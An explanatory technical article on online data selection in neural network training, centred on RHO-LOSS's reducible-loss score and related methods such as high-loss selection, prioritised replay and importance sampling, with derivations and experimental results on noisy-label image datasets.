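# Online data selection by a model's own training loss: RHO-LOSS, JEST and how to reproduce and audit such runs

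## How a model can choose its own training batches

In online data selection, a neural network's current state helps determine which examples it trains on next. At each step, a program draws more examples than it needs, scores each one using the network's current loss, and trains the network only on those that score best. The aim is to spend less computation on examples that change the network little or make it worse, such as pictures it already classifies correctly or pictures with the wrong label. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, RHO-LOSS, in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* and tested it mainly on image classifiers. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) introduced another, JEST, for models that match images to captions, in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*.

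### Loss, gradient steps and epochs

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell(x;\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on an example $x$. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

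Training lowers the average loss. The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so a gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. A gradient over the whole dataset costs too much to compute at every step, and the program uses the average over a small batch $\mathcal{T}_t$ of $b$ examples instead:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}_t}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x;\theta_t)$$

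This update rule is stochastic gradient descent, where $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets their size. Common variants such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, so the full state of a run includes those averages as well as the parameters.

Normally the program shuffles the dataset, splits it into batches and trains on them in order. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. With 50,000 examples and batches of 64, an epoch takes about 780 steps, and each example is used in exactly one of them. This procedure, here called uniform sampling, is the baseline for judging any selection method.

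### The selection loop

Online selection puts a choice in front of each gradient step. The model in training, the learner, goes through the same four operations again and again:

1. **Draw.** The program takes a candidate batch $\mathcal{C}_t$ of $B$ examples at random from the dataset.
2. **Score.** It runs the learner on every candidate with the current parameters $\theta_t$ and computes a score from the resulting losses.
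3. **Keep.** It retains $b$ of the candidates, chosen by score, as the training batch $\mathcal{T}_t$ and drops the others.
4. **Update.** It takes one gradient step on the training batch, and the next round begins with the new parameters.

The filtering ratio, $1 - b/B$, is the share of candidates that the program drops. In their vision experiments, Mindermann and colleagues typically drew 320 candidates and kept 32, a filtering ratio of 0.9. Evans and colleagues used the same ratio but kept 32,768 out of 327,680. Scoring requires only a forward pass, which computes the loss without the gradient, so scoring ten examples takes much less compute than training on ten.

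Two equations describe the loop:

$$\mathcal{T}_t = S(\theta_t,\,\mathcal{C}_t) \qquad\text{(selection)}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t,\,\mathcal{T}_t) \qquad\text{(update)}$$

$S$ is the selection rule, the complete procedure that turns the learner's state and a candidate batch into a training batch. $U$ is the optimiser's step. Some selection rules also take other inputs, such as random numbers or a second model's losses. The selection is online because $S$ depends on $\theta_t$.

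A shuffled run uses only the update equation, and a random number generator picks its batches. Anyone with the dataset, the shuffling code and the seed can therefore list every batch before training starts. With selection, no such list exists in advance, because the batch at step 1,000 depends on the model's parameters at that step, which depend on every earlier batch. This feedback affects both what the model learns and how someone can later repeat the run.

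The program can still draw candidates uniformly. In RHO-LOSS, it shuffles the dataset and considers each example once per epoch, so at a filtering ratio of 0.9 it trains on a tenth of the dataset in a full epoch. A skipped example comes up again in the next epoch, when the learner has changed and the score may be different. However, Mindermann and colleagues note that large runs on web data often reach state-of-the-art performance in less than half an epoch. In those runs, a skipped example usually doesn't come up again.

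### Offline and online selection

Data selection is much older than this loop, and most of it happens offline, before the first gradient step. The simplest method is to filter the dataset once. For example, Evans and colleagues used a subset of WebLI, a very large collection of images and captions from the web, containing about 100 million pairs that had passed filters for text quality, image quality and the match between the two. Training on such a subset is ordinary shuffled training on a smaller dataset, even when a neural network does the filtering, provided that network is not the learner itself as it trains.

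In curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2009, the designer ranks the training material by difficulty and presents it in a fixed order from easy to hard. The batches change over the run, but in the notation above, $\mathcal{T}_t$ depends only on the step number $t$ and not on $\theta_t$. A model that learns the easy material early therefore still has to train on the rest of it. Mindermann and colleagues point out that a curriculum has no mechanism for skipping examples the model has already learnt.

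Only selection by the current learner adapts as the learner changes. Suppose a clothing classifier already recognises T-shirts but still confuses jackets with coats. RHO-LOSS will skip most T-shirts in the next candidate batch because their loss is low, and select jackets and coats instead. If the classifier later gets worse at T-shirts, their loss will rise and RHO-LOSS will select them again. Evans and colleagues argue for online selection because an example's relevance can change during training, and a fixed filter does not adjust to that.

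The evidence that online selection beats offline selection is narrow. Mindermann and colleagues compared RHO-LOSS with one offline method, Selection-via-Proxy. Their version used a trained network to select, before the main run, the examples on which its predictions were most uncertain. On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million web images with unreliable labels, training on those examples gave a final accuracy of 55%, compared with 70% for uniform sampling and 72% for RHO-LOSS. Uncertain predictions are often a sign of bad labels, so the result is stronger evidence against this filter than against offline filtering in general.

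### High-loss selection

The obvious score is the loss itself. High-loss selection trains on the examples that the learner currently gets most wrong, on the reasoning that they have the most room for improvement. Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, gave the idea its standard early form. Their version has no candidate batch. The program keeps the latest known loss of every example in the dataset, sorts the examples from highest to lowest, and draws the example at rank $i$ out of $N$ with probability

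$$p_i \propto s^{-i/N}$$

The number $s$ is the selection pressure. With $s = 100$, the example with the highest loss is about a hundred times as likely to enter the batch as the one with the lowest, and with $s = 1$, all examples are equally likely.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this sped up training by a factor of about five. After Loshchilov and Hutter tuned the settings of both the ordinary and the selective versions, the factor was about three. Under strong selection pressure ($s = 10^8$), the loss fell even faster for the first ten epochs but then stopped falling, and some runs risked diverging. This was partly because the recorded losses were out of date, since an example's loss is updated only when the program trains on it again. Recomputing all the losses every two epochs drastically improved the results at that pressure, with an estimated overhead of 20%.

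Drawing a candidate batch is a neater way to avoid stale scores. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, drew a large batch, scored its examples with the current parameters and sampled a smaller batch from it. This way, the program never has to sort the whole dataset, which would be impractical for a web-scale collection.

The main weakness of high-loss selection is that it favors mislabeled examples, even when the scores are fresh. A wrong label keeps the loss high for as long as the model is right about the picture. When Mindermann and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, high-loss selection chose far more of the corrupted images than uniform sampling did. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with this noise, high-loss selection finished at 28% accuracy and uniform sampling at 85%. Loshchilov and Hutter had already seen signs of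 trouble outside MNIST, when their method beat drawing examples independently at random but did not beat shuffling in preliminary experiments on CIFAR-10.

Selecting data by the learner's loss alone has also helped little in newer experiments on other kinds of model. Evans and colleagues got small gains when they used the learner's loss to discard half of the candidates, but the gains disappeared quickly as they discarded more. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 64 out of every 128 candidates. Averaged over four tasks, keeping the candidates with the highest losses scored 52.8, barely above the 52.6 from keeping a random half and below the 54.2 from training on all 128. RHO-LOSS and JEST address this weakness by subtracting a second model's loss from the learner's, which gives the reducible loss.

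### Prioritised experience replay

Reinforcement learning arrived at the same idea independently and in the same year. An agent that learns by acting, for instance by playing a video game, can store its experiences and train on them repeatedly, a practice known as experience replay. Each stored item, a transition, records a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replaced uniform draws from this memory with draws that favour surprising transitions. Their measure of surprise is the temporal-difference error $\delta_i$, the gap between the agent's estimate of future reward before the transition and its revised estimate afterwards. They set a priority $p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$ and drew transition $i$ with probability

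$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

An exponent of $\alpha = 0$ gives uniform draws, and larger values favour large errors more strongly. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every transition some chance of being drawn again. A second variant uses the rank of the error instead of its size.

Adding the rank-based variant to DQN, then a leading game-playing algorithm, raised the score on 41 of 49 Atari games. Schaul and colleagues also warned that the temporal-difference error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy and becomes a problem when some transitions are unlearnable. High-loss selection has the same weakness on mislabelled data. The scheme is still in use, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formulas as background for work on language models.

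### Importance sampling and its correction

Drawing some examples more often than others changes the average gradient. If hard examples make up a tenth of the dataset and half of every batch, the learner moves as though half of the dataset were hard. Importance sampling is a statistical technique that keeps the uneven draws and removes this distortion. The program draws example $i$ with probability $p_i$ and multiplies its gradient $g_i$ by a weight $w_i = 1/(N p_i)$, so that frequent examples count for less each time they appear. The probabilities then cancel in the average:

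$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, w_i\, g_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,\frac{1}{N p_i}\,g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

The right-hand side is the gradient over the whole dataset, so the weighted estimate is unbiased.

Alain, Lamb and colleagues (2015), in *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling*, point out that the variance of the weighted gradient is lowest when the probability of drawing an example is proportional to the length of its gradient. For example, if a dataset has two examples with gradients 2 and 10, the true average is 6. Drawing one example uniformly gives the right average over many draws, but each draw is off by 4. Sampling in proportion to the gradients gives the examples probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6. Multiplying the gradients by weights of 3 and 0.6 corrects for the uneven sampling, and the result is 6 whichever example is drawn. Without the weights, the average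 would be about 8.7. Real gradients are vectors that point in different directions, so this method reduces the variance but doesn't eliminate it.

Computing that length for every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Katharopoulos and Fleuret derived an upper bound on it that needs only a forward pass. They switched importance sampling on only when their estimate of the variance reduction justified the extra computation. It does not in the first iterations, because all examples then have gradients of about the same length. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) extends this work by estimating the variance reduction from only the batches the program has already drawn.

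Geoffrey Hinton, who used importance sampling on handwritten digits in 2007, warned against extreme sampling probabilities. An easy example might develop a large gradient while it is rarely sampled, and multiplying that gradient by 100 to correct for this "could give the network a shock". Schaul and colleagues raised the correction weight to a power $\beta$ that grows to 1 by the end of training. The correction is therefore partial until the learner is close to its final state, when they judged the bias to matter most.

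RHO-LOSS and JEST do not make this correction. RHO-LOSS cannot make it in this form, because it always keeps the highest-scoring examples. In the example with two gradients, a rule that keeps the larger one would produce 10 at every step, and no weight on the second example can restore the contribution of the first, which has zero probability of being selected. JEST draws its batches at random with probabilities that depend on the scores, so a correction by weighting is conceivable. Evans and colleagues tried re-weighting the selected data, and performance fell. Loshchilov and Hutter also found that adding importance-sampling weights to high-loss selection lowered validation accuracy on MNIST in every case they tried.

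Importance sampling is meant to reach the ordinary training objective with less noise. Mindermann and colleagues instead aim for low loss on data outside the training set, and they accept the bias that selection introduces because, they argue, it can improve test performance. Without a correction for this bias, the model follows the average gradient of the selected examples, and that average shifts during training because the selection rule depends on the model.

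## Scoring examples by reducible loss: RHO-LOSS

RHO-LOSS scores a candidate as the learner's loss on it minus the loss of a reference model, a second network trained on separate data. A mislabelled picture usually has a high loss under both networks, so its score is low and the program drops it. Mindermann and colleagues derived this score to find the candidate that, if trained on, would most reduce the learner's loss on new data.

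### Deriving the score

A holdout set is a sample from the same source as the training data on which the learner does not train. The learner's average loss on it is an estimate of its loss on new data. Let $x$ be a candidate's input and $y$ its label. Let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be all the data the learner has trained on before step $t$, and let $\mathcal{D}_{ho}$ be the holdout set, with inputs $\mathbf{x}_{ho}$ and labels $\mathbf{y}_{ho}$. The loss of a model that has learnt from some data $\mathcal{D}$ is

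$$L[y\mid x;\mathcal{D}] = -\log p(y\mid x;\mathcal{D})$$

The best candidate is the one that makes the holdout labels most probable once the learner has trained on it:

$$\underset{(x,y)\in\mathcal{C}_t}{\arg\max}\;\log p(\mathbf{y}_{ho}\mid \mathbf{x}_{ho};\,\mathcal{D}_t\cup(x,y))$$

Computing this directly would take far too long, because the program would have to train a copy of the learner on each candidate and run every copy over the whole holdout set. On CIFAR-10, Mindermann and colleagues held out 25,000 of the 50,000 training images, so a single choice among 320 candidates would take 320 trial updates and 8 million forward passes.

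Bayes' rule removes the need for trial updates. It rewrites the probability of the holdout labels given the candidate in terms of the reverse, the probability of the candidate's label given the holdout set:

$$p(\mathbf{y}_{ho}\mid \mathbf{x}_{ho};\mathcal{D}_t\cup(x,y)) = \frac{p(y\mid x;\,\mathcal{D}_{ho},\mathcal{D}_t)\;p(\mathbf{y}_{ho}\mid\mathbf{x}_{ho},x;\,\mathcal{D}_t)}{p(y\mid x,\mathbf{x}_{ho};\,\mathcal{D}_t)}$$

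The next step uses conditional independence. In this kind of model, an input without its label has no effect on the prediction for another input. A picture of a coat teaches a classifier nothing about coats until someone supplies the label. The unlabelled $x$ therefore drops out of the prediction for the holdout set, and the unlabelled $\mathbf{x}_{ho}$ drops out of the prediction for the candidate:

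$$p(\mathbf{y}_{ho}\mid \mathbf{x}_{ho};\mathcal{D}_t\cup(x,y)) = \frac{p(y\mid x;\,\mathcal{D}_{ho},\mathcal{D}_t)\;p(\mathbf{y}_{ho}\mid\mathbf{x}_{ho};\,\mathcal{D}_t)}{p(y\mid x;\,\mathcal{D}_t)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the probabilities of the candidate's label into losses:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}_{ho}\mid \mathbf{x}_{ho};\mathcal{D}_t\cup(x,y)) = \underbrace{L[y\mid x;\mathcal{D}_t]}_{\text{learner's loss}} - \underbrace{L[y\mid x;\mathcal{D}_{ho},\mathcal{D}_t]}_{\text{loss with the holdout set added}} + \log p(\mathbf{y}_{ho}\mid\mathbf{x}_{ho};\mathcal{D}_t)$$

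The final term does not depend on the candidate, so it does not affect how candidates rank. Dropping it leaves the learner's loss minus the loss of a model trained on both the same data and the holdout set.

For example, suppose the learner gives a candidate's correct label a probability of 0.2, and would give it 0.6 if it had also learnt from the holdout set. The two losses are 1.6 and 0.5, and the score is their difference, 1.1, which is the logarithm of 3. According to the equations, training on this candidate would make the holdout labels, taken together, three times as probable. The program can therefore find how much a candidate helps predict the holdout set by measuring how much the holdout set helps predict the candidate. An earlier workshop paper by Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021), *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning, and not yet learned*,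 derived the same score from information theory, where this symmetry is a standard property of pointwise mutual information.

The derivation assumes the learner trains on one example at a time, but RHO-LOSS selects a whole batch by keeping the $b$ candidates with the highest scores. Mindermann and colleagues argue that this is nearly optimal as long as each example has little effect on the scores of the others, which is plausible because a single gradient step barely changes the model's predictions. JEST scores a batch as a whole, so it does not need this assumption.

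### A worked example with five candidates

Suppose the program has to keep two of these five candidates:

| Candidate | Kind of example | Learner's loss | Reference model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Already learnt | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | Mislabelled | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| C | Learnable, not yet learnt | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| D | Outlier | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| E | Learnable, partly learnt | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

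High-loss selection keeps B, which has the wrong label, and D, a kind of picture that rarely appears in new data. Choosing the lowest reference loss keeps A and E. This avoids the wrong label but uses half of the batch on a picture the learner already classifies correctly with a probability of about 90%. Reducible loss keeps C and E. The learner gives C's correct label a probability of 14% and the reference model gives it 67%, so other data from the same source evidently contain what is needed to classify C correctly.

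Mindermann and colleagues call the reference model's loss the irreducible loss, because it approximates the loss that remains however much other data a model sees. Some of this loss can come from real ambiguity. If people label a type of garment "shirt" 70% of the time and "blouse" 30% of the time, the best possible classifier still has a loss of 0.36 on examples labeled "shirt" and 1.2 on those labeled "blouse". Selecting by high loss would keep picking the "blouse" examples, even though their reducible loss falls to about zero once the learner predicts the right proportions.

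This reasoning holds only if the reference model has not trained on the candidate. A reference model that had memorised B's wrong label would have a low loss on B, and B would then have the highest score in the table.

The example also shows two limits of the score. RHO-LOSS ranks the candidates but sets no minimum score, so it fills the batch even when no candidate is very useful. If the learner's loss later falls to 0.6 on C and 0.4 on E, their scores drop to 0.2 and 0.1, and the outlier D ranks first with 0.4. The score also doesn't show why the reference model does badly on an example. It falls by the same amount whether the label is wrong, the example is rare, or the reference model is too weak to learn a valid but difficult distinction.

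### Three approximations

Computing the exact score requires Bayesian inference, which averages the predictions of all possible parameter settings, weighted by how well each fits the data. This is impossible for a neural network of any useful size, so Mindermann and colleagues made three approximations.

RHO-LOSS replaces Bayesian inference with gradient descent, so each of the two losses comes from a single ordinary network. It also keeps the reference model fixed, which changes that model's loss from $L[y\mid x;\mathcal{D}_{ho},\mathcal{D}_t]$ to $L[y\mid x;\mathcal{D}_{ho}]$ and lets the program compute it once for every training example before the run begins. The reference model is also smaller than the learner. A small reference model can have a higher loss than a well-trained learner, in which case the reducible loss is negative.

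Mindermann and colleagues tested how much these changes affect the ranking by comparing each version of the score with a near-exact one. They used QMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and gave 10% of the images random labels. The near-exact score came from a group of five networks that they retrained to convergence after every selected batch. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the candidates in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

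| Version of the score | Rank correlation with the near-exact score |
|---|---|
| One network instead of five, still trained to convergence | 0.75 |
| One gradient step per batch | 0.76 |
| Reference model no longer updated | 0.63 |
| Reference model with a quarter of the parameters | 0.51 |

Each row adds one change to the row above it. The figures are averages over the first epoch and three runs.

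With a rank correlation of 0.51, the score that takes the least compute keeps a good part of the near-exact ordering. The two scores may still select different examples, because the correlation describes the whole candidate batch and RHO-LOSS uses only the top of the ranking. If the scores were jointly normal, this correlation would mean that about a third of the candidates in one score's top tenth were also in the other's, compared with a tenth by chance. Real losses are more skewed, so this is only a rough guide.

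The correlation may also understate how similar the scoring methods are. Each version trained on the examples it selected, and the networks drifted apart over the epoch. Mindermann and colleagues note that this drift caused some of the disagreement. The test also covers only the beginning of training on one easy dataset, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the approximations remain late in a long run.

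Agreement with the near-exact score is a poor guide to the learner's final accuracy. Mindermann and colleagues compared fixed and updated reference models in full training runs. On CIFAR-10, the learner reached 60% accuracy in 13 epochs with the updated model and 18 with the fixed one. But with the updated model it stopped improving at 88%, while with the fixed model it reached 90% after 102 epochs. The same happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

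Their explanation is that updating the reference model can lead the program to reselect bad examples that it first selected by accident. Training on such an example lowers the learner's loss on it a little. If the reference model trains on it too, the reference loss also falls, so the difference between the two losses stays large and the program may select the example again in the next epoch. With a fixed reference loss, the score falls along with the learner's loss. In a further test with 20% random labels, the updated version did select more corrupted images, especially late in training, and finished at 86.1% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the fixed version.

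In the workshop paper, Mindermann and colleagues wrote that a fixed reference model is a reasonable substitute for an updated one if the learner has seen much less data than the holdout set contains, or if the reference model has too little capacity to benefit from the additional data. Their main experiment on Clothing-1M didn't meet the first condition for long, because the reference model trained on 10% of the dataset, and at a filtering ratio of 0.9 the learner trains on the same number of examples in one epoch.

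### Running the method

Before the main run, the program passes every training example through the reference model and stores the loss. At each step, it subtracts the stored values from the learner's current losses and trains on the candidates with the largest differences. Selection uses random numbers only to shuffle the candidates.

The stored losses have to stay matched to the right examples after shuffling, so the code that Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues published with the paper requires every dataset to return an example's position in the full dataset along with its input and label. A mismatch might not stop the program. The run would look normal, but the scores would be nearly meaningless because the code would be subtracting the losses of unrelated examples.

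Data augmentation makes the subtraction slightly inexact. Image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each picture, so the learner sees a different version every time, but Mindermann and colleagues computed the reference losses once, on the unaltered pictures. They found that using altered pictures made little difference and took more computation.

Batch normalisation has a larger effect. This technique, common in image networks, rescales the values inside the network by their mean and variance over the current batch, so an example's loss depends on which other examples are in the batch. Mindermann and colleagues computed these statistics over the candidate batch for scoring and over the training batch for the update. They warn that these choices "can affect performance a lot" and recommend testing on each new dataset whether scoring works better with batch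 statistics or with the fixed averages that the network normally uses after training.

### The Clothing-1M experiment

The main test in the 2022 paper used Clothing-1M, a dataset of web images in 14 clothing classes. The learner was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet photos. The reference model was a smaller ResNet-18 that reached only 62% accuracy. RHO-LOSS brought the learner to 69% accuracy in 2 epochs, while uniform sampling took 30. RHO-LOSS ended at 72% and uniform sampling at 70%. High-loss selection never reached 69% and ended at 65%. The next fastest method after RHO-LOSS was Katharopoulos and Fleuret's importance sampling by gradient length, which took 9 epochs to reach 69% and ended at 70%.

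Mindermann and colleagues use "epoch" in an unusual sense. For RHO-LOSS, an epoch includes gradient steps on only a tenth of the dataset. The paper does not explicitly say what an epoch of uniform sampling contains, but its other figures imply the answer. It reports the same average speedup, 18 times over five kinds of network, for both epochs and gradient steps. The two can only match if an epoch has the same number of steps under both methods, so an epoch of uniform sampling must also train on only a tenth of the dataset. The paper's estimate that RHO-LOSS needed 2.7 times less computation is consistent with this. If each epoch of uniform sampling had trained on the full dataset, it would have used ten times as much computation, and the saving would have been about 27 times.

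Uniform sampling needed about three passes through Clothing-1M to reach 69%. RHO-LOSS scored the dataset twice and took gradient steps on a number of examples equal to a fifth of it. That is about 15 times fewer gradient steps for this network, but the comparison leaves out the computation used for scoring.

These results date from 2022, and later tests have been less favourable. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) found that RHO-LOSS did no better than uniform sampling when both were given the same amount of compute to train the language model BERT. Even on images, *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) found that RHO-LOSS reached reasonable accuracy within a few epochs but then hardly improved, and ended below several newer selection methods. That paper proposes one of the competing methods, so it may not have used the most favourable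 settings for RHO-LOSS.

### Mislabelled examples

Mindermann and colleagues also tested smaller datasets, in which they switched each training label at random with a probability of 10% and counted how many of the selected examples had a switched label. Uniform sampling selects about 10% mislabelled examples, the same share as in the dataset. Selecting by gradient length or by high loss picked far more, and in the workshop paper the examples with the highest loss were "overwhelmingly" the mislabelled ones. RHO-LOSS picked fewer than uniform sampling, whether the reference model was as large as the learner or much smaller. A small reference model is good enough here because even a large one can't predict a random label from other data.

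High-loss selection can fail badly partly because of the batch sizes. If 10% of labels are wrong, a candidate batch of 320 examples contains 32 mislabeled ones on average, which is also the number of examples the program keeps. Once the learner is good enough that mislabeled examples have the highest losses, they can fill almost the entire training batch and make the learner worse.

The table shows how many epochs each method needed to reach a target accuracy, with its final accuracy in brackets. "Epoch" has the same meaning here as for Clothing-1M. CINIC-10 is a larger set of small photographs than CIFAR-10, with the same kind of classes.

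| Dataset | Target | High-loss selection | Uniform sampling | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 129 (90%) | not reached (87%) | 65 (91%) |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 85% | not reached (28%) | not reached (85%) | 49 (91%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.5% | not reached (42%) | 133 (54%) | 77 (61%) |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 47.5% | not reached (4%) | 116 (50%) | 65 (60%) |
| CINIC-10 | 77.5% | not reached (36%) | 97 (80%) | 38 (83%) |
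| CINIC-10, 10% wrong labels | 67.5% | not reached (16%) | 38 (78%) | 17 (82%) |

On clean CIFAR-10, high-loss selection ended with higher accuracy than uniform sampling, and it collapsed only when some labels were wrong. RHO-LOSS reached 91% in both cases. The results only partly support Mindermann and colleagues' claim that the speedup of RHO-LOSS over uniform sampling grows with label noise. On CINIC-10, the speedup falls from 2.6 times with clean labels to 2.2 times with noisy ones at the targets in the table, but rises from 1.4 to 1.8 times at a lower pair of targets. The clean and noisy speedups are not strictly comparable because the noisy runs have lower targets.

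An independent study found the same weakness in high-loss selection a year earlier. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, tested Selective Backprop, which keeps each example with a probability that rises with its loss. They replaced a quarter or half of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and measured the lowest error each method reached:

| Share of random labels | Ordinary training | Keeping about half | Keeping about a third |
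|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 8.5% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 33.7% |

On clean data, keeping a third of the examples barely reduced accuracy, and the learner reached a given error after training on only a third as many examples. Accuracy fell further as the share of random labels grew and as selection became stricter. Corrupted images had a similar effect. When half of the images were random pixels, keeping a third of the examples raised the error from 6.7% with ordinary training to 17.9%.

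Hu and colleagues tried to fix the method without a second model by selecting examples according to how uncertain the learner's prediction was, ignoring whether it matched the label. This helped considerably with random labels, because a learner can be confident about a picture whose label is wrong. It did slightly worse than selection by loss on images of random pixels, which also leave the learner uncertain. A reference model covers both cases, because neither a random label nor a random image becomes predictable with more data from elsewhere.

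However, avoiding bad examples is not enough. Mindermann and colleagues also tested selection by the lowest reference loss, the rule that keeps A and E in the worked example. Training with this rule ended at 48% accuracy on Clothing-1M and 60% on clean CIFAR-10, far below uniform sampling on both. The rule's scores never change, so it keeps choosing the same easy examples after the learner has learnt them.

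### How much of the gain comes from extra data

The comparison on the smaller datasets gives RHO-LOSS an advantage unrelated to its selection rule. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every method trained its learner on half of the training images. RHO-LOSS used the other half to train its reference model, so information from those images reached the learner through the scores. Uniform sampling never used that half. Mindermann and colleagues intended this set-up to imitate web-scale training, where data are so plentiful that setting some aside still leaves enough for the learner.

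They also ran a version without this advantage, using the full training set for both methods. For RHO-LOSS, they trained two reference models on half of the data each and used each one to score the half it had not seen. The table compares final accuracies on clean labels in the two set-ups:

| Dataset | Separate holdout set: uniform | Separate holdout set: RHO-LOSS | No separate holdout set: uniform | No separate holdout set: RHO-LOSS |
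|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 91% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 61% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 80% | 83% | 80.1% | 82.1% |

The lead of RHO-LOSS shrinks from 7 percentage points to 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and from 4 points to 1.4 on CIFAR-10. With two or three runs per result, a lead of 0.3 points means little. Most of the gain in final accuracy on these two datasets therefore seems to depend on the additional data. The gain in speed does not depend on that data. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, RHO-LOSS reached 90% accuracy in 47 epochs, while uniform sampling took 177. On CIFAR-100, RHO-LOSS reached 65% in 87 epochs and uniform sampling in 142.

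Clothing-1M is a fairer comparison in this respect, because uniform sampling used the whole dataset and the reference model trained on a tenth of the same images. The reference model also scored that tenth, where its losses were less useful for detecting wrong labels, though the final result suggests that the harm was limited.

### Rare classes

According to the derivation, the score should favour examples that resemble the holdout set. To test this in practice, Mindermann and colleagues made a dataset called CIFAR100 Relevance. They kept all the images from 20 randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-100 and only 6% of the images from the other 80, so about 80% of the data came from those 20 classes. An image from one of the common classes was 17 times as likely to appear in the test data as one from a rare class.

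High-loss selection and selection by gradient length picked more images from the rare classes than uniform sampling did, while RHO-LOSS picked somewhat fewer. The reference model had seen few examples of the rare classes, so its loss on them was high, which lowered their reducible loss. The workshop paper reports a similar result for data that included random-pixel images. Reducible loss selected fewer of these images than BALD, a method that selects examples on which a model's predictions are uncertain.

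Whether this is desirable depends on the model's purpose. Mindermann and colleagues regard rare examples as less worth learning because they contribute little to average accuracy on new data. Hu and colleagues consider difficult or infrequent examples more useful for training than typical ones, and regard only corrupted examples as harmful. Both views are compatible with the results on wrong labels, but they differ on candidates like D, which is unusual but correctly labelled. A model that has to work on rare cases, such as an uncommon disease in medical images, may need many examples like D.

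RHO-LOSS can raise or lower a rare group's chance of selection. Mindermann and colleagues point out that a learner picks up common groups faster, which leaves the rare ones with a higher loss and a better chance of selection. But rare examples also count for less in the holdout loss, which lowers their score. In the CIFAR100 Relevance test, the second effect was slightly stronger. The experiment measured which images the method selected but did not report the learner's accuracy on the rare classes.

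One remedy is to use a holdout set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The reference model then learns the rare groups better, so their examples score higher even though the training data remain unbalanced. Mindermann and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. *REDUCR* (2023) changes the score instead. It applies the same derivation separately to the holdout examples of each class, with a reference model for each, and gives more weight to the class on which the learner does worst. The holdout loss that cancels out in RHO-LOSS now differs between classes, so *REDUCR* keeps it as a third term in the score. That term is equal for two candidates of the same class, so the one with the larger difference between learner and reference loss still scores higher.

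## Choosing and maintaining the reference model

A candidate scores well only if the reference model predicts it well. The reference model therefore filters out noise, and its training data determine what the learner is steered towards. The derivation of RHO-LOSS doesn't require the holdout set to resemble the learner's training data. If the holdout set consists mostly of medical images, the score favours candidates that help with medical images.

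### Training on held-out data

Mindermann and colleagues trained their reference model mainly on examples that the learner did not use, so that it could not memorise wrong labels among the candidates. Where they had no separate holdout set, they trained two reference models, each on one half of the data, and used each to score the other half. Training both takes about as much compute as training one model on all the data.

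The RHO-LOSS paper used the reference model checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen data, which was not always the one with the highest accuracy. This improved the results, and it saved compute because the loss usually reached its minimum early. The selection score uses the reference model's loss, not its accuracy, and the two can favor different checkpoints because a classifier often becomes overconfident as training continues. It may classify a few more images correctly while its loss on the remaining mistakes grows.

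If the two datasets overlap, the program selects too many of the reference model's own training examples, because the model's average loss is clearly lower on them than on other examples from the same source. Near-copies of the same photograph can cause this even after a careful split.

Using two reference models, each scoring half of the data, can also bias selection. If one model's losses are 0.2 higher on average, every example it scores is at a 0.2 disadvantage against the other half. Counting the selected examples from each half reveals this bias, since a random split should give roughly equal shares.

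### Size and reuse

A reference model can be much weaker than the learner and still be useful. Mindermann and colleagues used the ResNet-18 from their Clothing-1M experiment, which had 62% accuracy, as the reference model for 40 runs with five kinds of network. This model trained for 37 times fewer steps than each learner. Other developers using the same dataset could reuse such a model, whatever network they train.

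In the RHO-LOSS experiments on small image datasets, a simple convolutional network used as the reference model sped up training at least as much as a full-sized one. It had 21 times fewer parameters than the ResNet-18 learner, and its accuracy was 7 to 11.5 percentage points lower than the learner's. The same small network also sped up training for almost all of seven other learner architectures and almost all settings in a sweep over batch size, learning rate and weight decay. The exceptions were mostly cases in which uniform sampling also did badly, such as VGG11 on CIFAR-10, the architecture with the worst results under uniform sampling.

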